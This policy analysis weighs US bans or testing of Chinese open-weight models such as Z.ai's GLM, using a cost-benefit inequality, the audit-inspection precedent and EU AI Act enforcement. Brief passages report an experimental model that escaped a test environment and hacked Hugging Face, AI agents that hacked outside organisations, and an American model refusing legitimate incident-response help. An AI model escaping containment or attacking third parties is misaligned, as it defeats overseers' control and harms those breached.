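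American companies quickly organised against a ban. In a letter on 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies called a ban a "tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not face. Nearly half the founders in a Y Combinator survey used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies sent their own letter two days later. Google and OpenAI would both gain if cheaper Chinese rivals disappeared, but they added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

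Anthropic did not sign. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising a New York Times report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, but Amodei wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Both could be true, because a company can oppose a general ban on open models and still support penalties for distillation that would keep out particular Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that this is probably what Anthropic wants.

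The White House left open models out of its testing framework in August. Meanwhile, Congress worked on a milder bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory alleges that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations. The recommendations that The Next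 Web describes are for American AI providers to detect and frustrate the copying, and would not stop a business from using GLM.

The House committees' report of 20 November makes twelve recommendations under five aims: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley describes five of the recommendations: the AI bill of materials, an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. None of these five would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests.

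The committees investigated whether American companies must choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They concluded that no American open model competes on both price and performance. Banning Chinese models before such an American model exists would therefore raise costs for the companies the committees want to protect. The Select Committee had already recommended in 2025 that federal agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*.

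As of early December 2026, no general federal rule forbids private companies from hosting, selling access to or using GLM. Zhipu remains on the Entity List, the September advisory carries no penalties, and the bans on government use apply only to agencies and their contractors. A November Commerce Department rule restricts remote access to advanced American chips but does not restrict American access to Chinese models. Anthropic's models are the only frontier models the government is publicly known to have forced off the market, and their removal was temporary.

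### Who a ban would stop

Amodei's post, which Anthropic published during the July dispute, makes the clearest case against banning business use. He worries that criminals or terrorists could use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that authoritarian governments could build better models than the United States. A ban would prevent neither, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and an army can use a model it never publishes. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, but says that has never been his goal.

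He prefers compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and says they would work only if they were global and included China. If the United States required the tests on its own and excluded GLM because Z.ai refused them, the exclusion would hurt the same legitimate businesses as the ban he opposes, while malicious users would keep their copies.

The usual reply is that legitimate businesses are also at risk. The security company CrowdStrike reports that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* adds that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both integrated Zhipu models, and that code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor. The damage can spread even if nobody in this chain is malicious. Amodei's objection does not address this harm, which exclusion could reduce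 because businesses generally obey the law.

The House Homeland Security Committee supports the reply with the history of Huawei. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE endangered American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress ordered its removal in 2020 but at first provided $1.9 billion, well below what the carriers needed. It did not raise the total to about $5 billion until the end of 2024. The committees conclude that acting early is cheaper.

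The comparison is weaker on cost. Carriers had to send crews to replace equipment on towers, whereas DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately. The committees' other example, drones from the Chinese company DJI, suggests a compromise, because the government's December 2025 restrictions applied to new foreign-made drone models and components. An AI rule could similarly exclude only future versions of GLM, so businesses could keep the versions they already use.

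Excluding GLM models could leave American companies without a useful alternative when American models refuse to help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the breach involving OpenAI's models. According to preliminary accounts, an experimental model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face first tried an American model, but it treated the request for help as an attempt at hacking.

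GLM-5.2 was useful because it would do the work and Hugging Face could run it privately. A capable American open model might have served as well, and American developers could give trusted defenders versions with fewer restrictions. But a company under attack has no time to apply for special access. Even a testing requirement would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 if the test result had still been pending. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting security teams that run an untested model on their own servers.

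The committees' main example on the other side is the series of breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. The case is evidence that open models can help criminals do serious damage, but it gives little support for banning American businesses from using them. The banks and the Chinese download sites are outside the United States. An American exclusion rule could have helped those banks only if the threat of losing American customers had persuaded DeepSeek to change the model before publishing the weights, or not to publish them.

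## What a foreign developer gains and loses by submitting

A developer beyond the reach of American fines will submit a model for testing only if a pass is worth more to it than the test costs. For Z.ai, the value of a pass depends largely on how much the company earns from Americans, which is probably much less than GLM's popularity suggests.

### The choice as an inequality

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to submit the models it will release over the next year. Six quantities matter:

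- *V* is the profit that the developer itself earns in the United States.
- *p* is the chance that the government actually enforces the exclusion of an untested model.
- *q* is the chance that the developer's models pass.
- *B* is the benefit of a pass outside the United States, such as new customers in other countries.
- *C* is the cost of the test, including any changes and delays.
- *H* is the cost at home and from disclosure, such as lost Chinese customers or exposed secrets.

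A developer that doesn't submit keeps its American profit only if the government fails to enforce the exclusion, so its expected profit there is (1 − *p*)*V*.

A developer that submits pays *C* + *H* whatever the result. If it passes, it keeps *V* and gains *B*. If it fails, it is back where it would have been without submitting, and can expect (1 − *p*)*V*. Its expected profit is therefore:

*q*(*V* + *B*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*V* − *C* − *H*

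Subtracting the (1 − *p*)*V* it could have had without submitting leaves *q*(*pV* + *B*) − *C* − *H*. The developer gains by submitting if:

***q*(*pV* + *B*) > *C* + *H***

American profit counts only in proportion to *p*, because without enforcement the developer would have kept that profit anyway.

The inequality slightly overstates the case for submitting. It assumes that failing does no extra harm, but an official finding that a model is dangerous would make enforcement more likely and could worry customers elsewhere. It also assumes that nobody else gets the model tested. With open weights, CAISI or an American host could do that, and Z.ai might get a passing result without paying anything. A publicly funded registry, like the one Thomas proposes, would therefore weaken the developer's reason to cooperate.

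### Z.ai's finances

Z.ai has grown quickly but still loses money. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, revenue in the first half of 2026 was RMB 954 million (about $142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. It spent more than twice its revenue on research and development and lost RMB 2.07 billion. Cloud services, which include the API and the coding subscriptions, brought in 86.5% of revenue, up from 15.2%. The gross margin on cloud services, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing, was 24.6%.

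Analysts expect Z.ai's full-year revenue to be RMB 5 billion, or about $745 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. To meet that forecast, Z.ai would have to earn over four times as much in the second half as in the first. In July the broker KGI (2026) put its annualised revenue at about $1 billion.

Z.ai doesn't publish its American revenue. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its earlier registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, says revenue came "substantially" from customers in China and therefore gives no breakdown by country. The documents for its January 2026 stock market listing gave slightly more detail. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, Z.ai earned about RMB 860,000 (roughly $123,000) from installing models on American customers' own equipment, compared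 with almost RMB 18 million in Malaysia and Singapore.

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that 11.6% of Z.ai's total revenue in the first half of 2025 came from overseas. But the underlying amounts match only the revenue from such installations, about 0.5% of which came from the United States. Z.ai now earns most of its money from cloud services, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026. Asia Tech Review attributes the recent growth to products anyone in the world can buy, so the American share could be far above 0.5%.

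### A worked example

The example below uses the analysts' revenue forecast and the reported margin on cloud services, and the other numbers are assumptions. Gross margin is the right measure because Z.ai would have to pay to train its models even without American customers.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $745 million | Analysts' forecast |
| American share of revenue | 10% | Assumed |
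| Margin on American sales | 24.6% | Reported for all cloud services |
| *V*, American profit | $18.3 million | Calculated from the three rows above |
| *p*, chance of enforcement | 0.5 | Assumed |
| *q*, chance of passing | 0.7 | Assumed |
| *B*, benefit elsewhere | $5 million | Assumed |
| *C*, testing and changes | $5 million | Assumed |
| *H*, cost at home and from disclosure | $15 million | Assumed |

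The expected gain is 0.7 × (0.5 × 18.3 + 5), or about $9.9 million. The cost is $20 million, so Z.ai would not submit. Changing one number at a time shows how firm that answer is:

| Change | Expected gain | Cost | Submits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.9 million | $20 million | No |
| Enforcement is certain (*p* = 1) | $16.3 million | $20 million | No |
| A pass is certain (*q* = 1) | $14.2 million | $20 million | No |
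| Testing and changes cost nothing (*C* = 0) | $9.9 million | $15 million | No |
| American share rises to 30% | $22.7 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Benefit elsewhere rises to $20 million | $20.4 million | $20 million | Yes, barely |
| No cost at home or from disclosure (*H* = 0) | $9.9 million | $5 million | Yes |

An American regulator has most influence over enforcement, the difficulty of the test and its cost, but changing any one of these alone would not lead Z.ai to submit. Making enforcement certain and the test free would be just enough. Otherwise, the American share would have to reach about 26%, or *H* would have to fall below $4.9 million. If the American share were only 0.5%, as it was for installations in 2025, Z.ai would not submit even if *H* were zero.

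The answer would change if Z.ai's worldwide revenue reached about $1.9 billion, with the American share still at 10% and the other numbers unchanged. That is only two and a half times the forecast for 2026, and the company's revenue has recently grown faster than that.

In March, Z.ai reported that demand exceeded its available computing power. If that is still true, it could sell the capacity used by excluded Americans to other customers, and its loss would be smaller than *V*. An American profit of $18 million is also tiny compared with the money Z.ai has raised from investors. It raised about $4 billion from a share sale in July, and TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reported another large round in September.

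Investors, however, may care about the American market more than current profits suggest. Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June, then fell by almost half, according to The Standard. At HK$500 billion, a 1% fall would wipe out about $640 million, far more than any profit or cost in the example. The company would not lose that cash, but it would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount. If investors saw exclusion as the end of Z.ai's prospects abroad, its managers might submit for that reason alone.

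### Free weights, subscriptions and licences

The more freely a developer gives its model away, the less it loses from exclusion. Suppose an American host earns $50 million a year from selling access to GLM-5.2. Under the MIT licence, the host owes Z.ai nothing, so none of that income counts towards *V*. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they, too, had paid no Chinese developer.

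The host may therefore have a better reason than Z.ai to get the model tested. It has no Chinese customers to offend and none of Z.ai's secrets to protect, and enforcement against it is almost certain because American law can easily reach it. At the same 24.6% margin, its profit would be about $12.3 million. A 70% chance of keeping that profit is worth about $8.6 million, more than the test's assumed cost of $5 million.

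Subscriptions raise *V* because the money goes directly to Z.ai. *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) describes a GLM plan at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium tiers, part of an effort by Chinese companies to win over users put off by rising American prices. Z.ai has since raised its prices. *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026) reports that the middle tier of its coding plan in China went from 149 to 538 yuan (about $80) a month. At that price, about 200,000 American subscribers would bring in enough profit to change the answer in the example, but Knowledge Atlas Technology counted only 242,000 paying developers worldwide in its results for 2025.

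Developers can also earn more from open weights by changing the licence:

| Model | What large users must do under the licence |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a licence |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Keep the copyright notice when distributing copies |
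| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in annual revenue must sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | Companies that sell access to models and have over $10 billion in group revenue must pass a security review |

Moonshot went from asking for credit to requiring a contract in about a year. Z.ai's condition is officially about security and doesn't mention payment. But a cloud company that needs Z.ai's approval has to negotiate, and AWS now pays Z.ai an undisclosed share of its GLM-5.3 revenue. Because AWS supplies the computing, Z.ai's costs on this income are probably low. A share of around 25% would earn Z.ai about as much per dollar of sales as its own cloud service does.

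These licences also make exclusion easier to enforce, because AWS would obey an order to stop selling access, and the payments to Z.ai would then end. Income from large American hosts therefore raises both *V* and *p*.

Withholding the weights has the strongest effect, because then every customer has to pay Z.ai or a host it has approved. According to ChinaTalk, Z.ai's prospectus predicted that open models would drive technical innovation while closed ones would lead in commercial services. If the company closes more of its models, the threat of exclusion will become more effective. However, Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement* describes wide distribution of open models as necessary for getting feedback from real use, so the company would lose some of that feedback by closing them.

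### Prestige and the trust of customers

Hassabis expects companies to want to be designated a "Frontier Lab". He writes that the designation would carry "significant prestige", and in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* he calls it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That prestige would be part of *B* in the inequality.

Prestige is a weak reason for a developer of open models to submit. The designation in Hassabis's plan depends on benchmark scores, so if the standards body can download a GLM model and run the benchmarks, Z.ai could earn the designation without submitting anything. CAISI has already given Z.ai much of this recognition by judging GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model of its time. Prestige would be a reason to cooperate only if the body reserved the designation for companies that submitted before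 release or passed the safety test.

The trust of large customers is probably worth more. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could treat the voluntary federal tests as a "seal of inspection". Such a test would help a bank that has to justify its choice of supplier. But the administration has described the tests as being for American models and has not said what results it will disclose, and a bank cannot rely on a seal without knowing what the test covered.

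Z.ai clearly knows that trust matters commercially. In September it apologised over a dispute about how its coding tool ZCode handled data and published the tool's source code, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026). It also planned controls that would let cloud customers prevent their data from being retained. Its *Interim Results Announcement* says businesses decide whether to use its models based on outside confirmation of the software flaws those models find. None of this required an American test, and Z.ai can choose its own outside reviewers and decide what they publish, which costs less and carries less risk than submitting to a foreign regulator.

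A pass would be worth far more if other countries accepted it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) compares the proposed American body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries' drug regulators rely on. If the governments of Malaysia and Singapore asked for an American pass before buying AI systems, *B* would include Z.ai's sales there. Z.ai earned RMB 18 million (under $3 million) from installations in the two countries, but *B* would need to reach about $19 million in the example, which would probably take several larger markets.

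### Secrets and pressure at home

Submitting a model before release would mean giving it to a government that has put Z.ai on the Entity List and accused it of copying American models. The NSA, which oversees the current cyber tests, is also an intelligence agency, and it could spend up to 30 days looking for weaknesses in a model that Chinese companies were about to adopt. An open model's weights would stay secret only until Z.ai published them, but if Z.ai intended to keep a model closed, the exposure would be permanent.

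Training records are even more sensitive because they would show how Z.ai achieves its results with less computing power than its American competitors, and they might contain evidence about the alleged distillation. If the allegations are true, that evidence could help the government build a case for sanctions. The records could also help clear the company if the allegations are false, but its managers would have to trust American officials to read them fairly. Z.ai would risk much less by submitting to a test that required only access to the model.

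The Entity List creates another problem if a model fails. Z.ai would need to know what went wrong to fix the model, but unpublished technical findings might count as American technology that officials or private testers can't send to a listed company without a licence. If the test was classified, Z.ai would learn even less. A developer that can't find out why it failed has a poor chance of passing next time, which lowers *q*.

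The chance of passing also depends on how strict the test is about open weights. A capable open model might be unable to pass a test that assumed users would remove its safeguards. At *q* = 0.2, the expected gain in the example drops to $2.8 million, less than the cost of the test alone. If Z.ai could pass only by keeping the weights private, *C* would also have to include everything it gains from publishing them.

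By submitting, the company could lose important customers at home. Telecoms companies and other public-sector clients provided 43% of its revenue from installations in 2025, according to ChinaTalk. If that share still held in 2026, they would bring in about $6 million a year in gross profit. Losing them alone would push *H* above $4.9 million, the point at which Z.ai would stop submitting in the example. The $15 million assumed there also allows for exposed secrets, worse relations with state investors and possible penalties under Chinese law. Chinese companies listed in New York faced a similar conflict when American inspectors wanted to see their audit papers.

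The cost at home, *H*, might be much lower if Beijing approved of the test, or even negative if officials saw passing it as proof of Chinese success. *H* is therefore the most uncertain number in the example, and neither Z.ai nor the American regulator controls it.

### The Seoul commitments

Z.ai has already promised some of what an American rule would demand. In May 2024, the company, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories, which also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release. They also agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

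The commitments are voluntary and don't oblige a company to submit to American testers. Signatories should consider outside evaluations where appropriate, such as those by independent evaluators or the company's home government. Z.ai could argue that reviews by Chinese security firms are enough.

Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu apparently missed that deadline, but its conduct has since improved in some respects. The *Interim Results Announcement* describes repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards and independent assessments of high-risk abilities before the weights come out. It also promises that outside institutions will always have a role in judging risks. The delays to the weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 suggest that Zhipu takes these measures seriously, since holding a model back has a commercial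 cost.

The central part of the Seoul promise is still missing. The announcement does not state how dangerous a model would have to be for Z.ai to keep its weights private, and the company has not published the results of its GLM-5.3 safety review. Without both, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai kept its promise or released a model it should have held back.

The signature makes submission a little easier. Z.ai has already begun to pay for outside testing, so an American test would add less to its costs than to those of a company starting from nothing. Its managers could also present cooperation as keeping an international promise, which might be more acceptable to Beijing than obeying an American order. But experience since Seoul gives little reason to expect that a voluntary commitment would be enough if Z.ai stood to lose more than it gained by submitting.

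### One version for America and another elsewhere

Some countries' rules change products worldwide because companies find it easier to follow the strictest rule everywhere. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, examines how this happens with European rules and identifies five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, a target that can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that the company can't profitably sell in different versions.

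The United States has a large market, but that matters less to a company that earns most of its revenue in China. American officials can test models well, but the institutions responsible are unsettled. The director of CAISI resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports that the office was thought to have lost influence in power struggles within the administration. The United States does not yet meet the condition of strict rules, because testing is voluntary.

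Bradford's fourth condition is easier to meet for rules about consumers than for rules about companies or capital. A business can move its headquarters to avoid a tax, but its American customers stay where they are. AI weakens this advantage because customers in Ohio can send their requests to a server in Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold find in *AI regulation* that avoiding a rule this way is much easier for digital products than for physical goods, which officials can seize at the border. Their example is Google Books, which scanned books in the United States under American copyright law and made the results available to readers in Europe.

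How easily Z.ai could offer a separate American version of its product depends on what the test requires. Asia Tech Review notes that Z.ai offers the same product in China and abroad, but the company could easily provide different versions through its own service. It could give American accounts stricter filters, or an older version that had passed, while everyone else used the latest model. But if the test required Z.ai to leave dangerous biology out of the initial training data, a separate American version would need a second, very expensive training run, so the company would probably make the change for everyone.

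A developer can also easily confine a required delay to one market. Z.ai released six versions in about eleven months, or roughly one every two months, according to its *Interim Results Announcement*. A 30-day wait before each release would take up almost half of that interval. The company could avoid most of the disruption by releasing each new version everywhere else first.

Z.ai could easily release two versions of an open-weight model, but this would do little to protect Americans. It could give AWS a tested version with strong safeguards and publish a less restricted one on ModelScope, where anyone in the United States could download it. American businesses would get a safer product from AWS, but the people regulators are most concerned about could still get the riskier version.

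Lancieri and colleagues expect neither the United States nor the European Union to impose its AI rules on the rest of the world, because other governments have too much at stake to allow it. They predict separate national rules with occasional cooperation. Applying Bradford's conditions to GLM leads to a similar conclusion. An American rule could change what Z.ai sells through American companies, and perhaps how it trains its models, but it probably wouldn't set the standard for everything Z.ai publishes.

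### An allied developer: Mistral

Mistral has the same problem with free weights. American companies can run many of its models without paying it, so it profits from only part of its American use. But the other terms in the inequality are more favourable.

Mistral differs from Z.ai most in *H*. France is an American ally, Mistral is not on the Entity List, and the French government is less likely to punish it for cooperating. If Mistral had the same numbers as Z.ai in the example, except that *H* was $2 million instead of $15 million, its expected gain would still be $9.9 million but its cost would fall to $7 million, so it would submit.

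Mistral would probably also pay less for the test. European law already requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to test them for serious risks. Mistral could reuse much of that work if the American test required similar evidence. Enforcement would also be more credible, because the United States could expect more help from French courts and officials than from Chinese ones. The risk of fines gives a company another reason to submit, which the inequality leaves out.

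Still, Mistral might not welcome an American test. It sells itself partly as a European alternative to American technology, and some of its customers might object if it gave unreleased models to the NSA. Passing could therefore lose it some European customers even if it gained American ones. Mistral might also dislike the possible delays. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its models after the June export controls, according to Axios, and OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A small foreign company would have less influence in such talks than either American company.

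Mistral also hosts GLM-5.4, so if Z.ai refused the test, Mistral would have to block American customers from that model or risk its own access to the American market. The United States could pressure Mistral this way even if it couldn't pressure Z.ai, but this would work only while Mistral earned more from its other American business than from selling GLM to Americans.

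## What happened when regulators demanded access to foreign firms

The estimate that Z.ai would refuse an American test uses assumed numbers, but foreign regulators have made comparable demands of Chinese firms. American audit inspectors gained access after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The European Union began enforcing its AI Act against developers in August 2026, with little visible effect on Chinese developers so far. Italy ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in 2025, but people in Italy could still use its models.

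### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, including a foreign firm, must register with the board and give inspectors access to its working papers, the records of what the auditors checked and found.

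Most governments let in inspectors from the U.S. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but China didn't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*, the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued rules in 2009 that limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds. A 2013 memorandum let the PCAOB request audit documents for particular investigations, but the board still could not conduct routine inspections, and Chinese auditors could not obey both countries' rules.

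Pressuring the auditors achieved little. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the large international accounting firms for withholding documents. A judge ordered a six-month suspension for four of them in 2014, but the SEC settled a year later for $500,000 from each. A suspension would have left many listed companies without an auditor, and the firms could not change Chinese policy.

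The politics changed in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented much of its sales. In December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which targeted the auditors' clients rather than the auditors. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors. If it does, the SEC must act against the listed companies that use the affected auditors. According to CCH, the original law required the SEC to ban trading in their shares after three consecutive years without inspection access.

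The three-year count began in December 2021, when the PCAOB (2021) found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong "because of positions taken by PRC authorities". The SEC started naming the companies at risk in March 2022 and added Alibaba in July. The first trading bans were due in 2024, but the Senate had already passed a bill to cut the three years to two, which would have brought the bans forward to 2023.

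China began to give way in April 2022, when its securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials must carry out most on-site inspections. On 26 August the two sides signed a protocol. According to Jones Day's *US and Chinese regulators sign agreement on access to audit materials* (2022), it allowed the PCAOB to:

- choose which audits to inspect;
- see complete working papers with nothing blacked out;
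- interview anyone at the audit firm;
- pass its findings to the SEC.

TMTPost reported that the PCAOB chose KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong for the first inspections without consulting the Chinese government. More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong in autumn 2022. On 15 December, the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) announced that the board had gained complete access for the first time and withdrew the 2021 findings. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* noted that this could spare hundreds of Chinese companies from delisting. Later that month, Congress still shortened the deadline to two years, so a new refusal would lead to a ban sooner.

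In inspection reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB described serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits it had examined. The auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions, though the companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong. In November 2023, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*, the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. Two of the firms had failed to stop staff cheating in internal training exams, and the third had issued a false audit report. The firms had a reason to pay because they needed PCAOB registration to keep their American-listed clients, whereas a developer with no American business would not have that reason.

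The PCAOB has apparently not reported a new refusal since 2022, and Chinese companies still trade in New York in 2026. A congressional commission counted 286 of them in March 2025, worth about $1.1 trillion. The arrangement depends on China continuing to consent, since the board can reconsider whether it has sufficient access whenever an authority blocks an inspection.

### Why the threat worked and what China kept

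The threat was credible because the law left officials little choice. Once the PCAOB had reported a refusal for the required number of years, the SEC had to ban trading, whether or not the president wanted a dispute with China. This mattered because a president may choose not to enforce a law, as happened at first with the TikTok law. The ban would also have been easy to carry out, because American exchanges and brokers handle the trades. Large Chinese companies could not assume they were safe, since the New York Stock Exchange had removed three Chinese telecoms companies in January 2021 under a separate order.

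Delisting would have hurt companies that mattered to the Chinese government. In September 2022, 262 Chinese companies worth about $775 billion were listed on American exchanges. Many could have moved their shares to Hong Kong, but they would have lost some investors and probably paid more to raise money. China's economy was already weak, and the government's campaign against technology companies had driven down share prices.

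An AI rule enforced through American hosts would put pressure on different people than in 2022. If Amazon lost one model, it could sell its customers another, so it would have little reason to lobby Beijing. Chinese officials would also have little reason to listen if it did. To create similar pressure, the rule would have to threaten something that Chinese companies or officials valued enough to change Chinese policy.

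China also kept some control over what the Americans could inspect. Two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York exchange, so their later audits would no longer be subject to American inspection. The Chinese regulator said that the Americans would receive papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. The inspectors could read papers containing some personal data but not copy them.

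A similar compromise is conceivable for AI. Chinese developers could submit models they wanted to sell to Americans and keep their most sensitive systems, such as those built for the state, off the American market. They would then comply with a market-access rule, but American officials would learn nothing about the systems that might worry them most.

The timing is less encouraging for a testing regime. American inspectors waited 13 years for access after the 2009 rules, and almost two after Congress passed the law, while Z.ai releases a new version of GLM about every two months. The inspectors also reviewed finished audits and never delayed a company's accounts, so their inspections were more like CAISI's tests of published weights than a test required before release.

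### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. It applies to companies that provide or use AI in the EU, wherever they are established, as Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* explains. GLM is what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks. The developer of such a model has to:

- keep technical documentation;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
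- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They do not need government approval before release, so the Act requires less of a foreign developer at that stage than Hassabis's plan eventually would.

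A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists the representative's tasks, including verifying compliance, keeping copies of the documents and dealing with the authorities. According to Friedl (2025), regulators can restrict or prohibit the model if the developer appoints nobody, and representatives themselves may face fines. A representative who believes the developer is breaking the rules must resign and inform the EU's AI Office. This system gives officials a local address to write to, which the American FRONTIER Act does not require.

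Open-source models get partial exemptions. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation or provide information to companies that build on the model. The Act also excuses them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemptions don't apply to models that carry systemic risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the same limit for the documentation exemption.

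GLM-5.2 has a free licence and public weights, so it should qualify for the exemptions unless it carries systemic risk. It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 qualifies, because Z.ai requires a security review from very large companies, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, excludes licences that limit use above a certain scale or require separate commercial permission. GLM-5.4 cannot qualify while its weights are private. Mistral sells access to it from servers in the EU, so Z.ai could hardly argue that the model has not reached the European market.

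The Act also sets a lower computing threshold, presuming systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in the American bills and state laws. GLM-5's initial training reached about 68% of the European threshold, so later training with about half as much computing would take the model over it. If GLM-5.5 has four times as many active parameters and Z.ai trains it on the same amount of text, its initial run would reach about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk but well below the American threshold.

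The Commission does not have to wait for that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the Commission can designate a smaller model directly if it considers the risk systemic.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Z.ai the limit would currently be €15 million, since 3% of its 2025 revenue is less. Collecting that sum in China would be as hard for the Commission as for an American agency.

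The Commission can also act against the model. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The developer of a closed model could carry out a recall by switching the model off, but a recall of GLM-5.2 would mostly affect European hosts.

Limited staff may force the Commission to be selective. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit has to watch all the leading American developers as well as the Chinese ones.

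The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, asking developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect the weights from theft, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published a training summary. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

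Most Chinese developers had published no summary, so they may well have been among those 30. But the first publicly named targets are American. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Still, the choice of targets suggests that the Commission starts with recent incidents and companies that reply to its letters.

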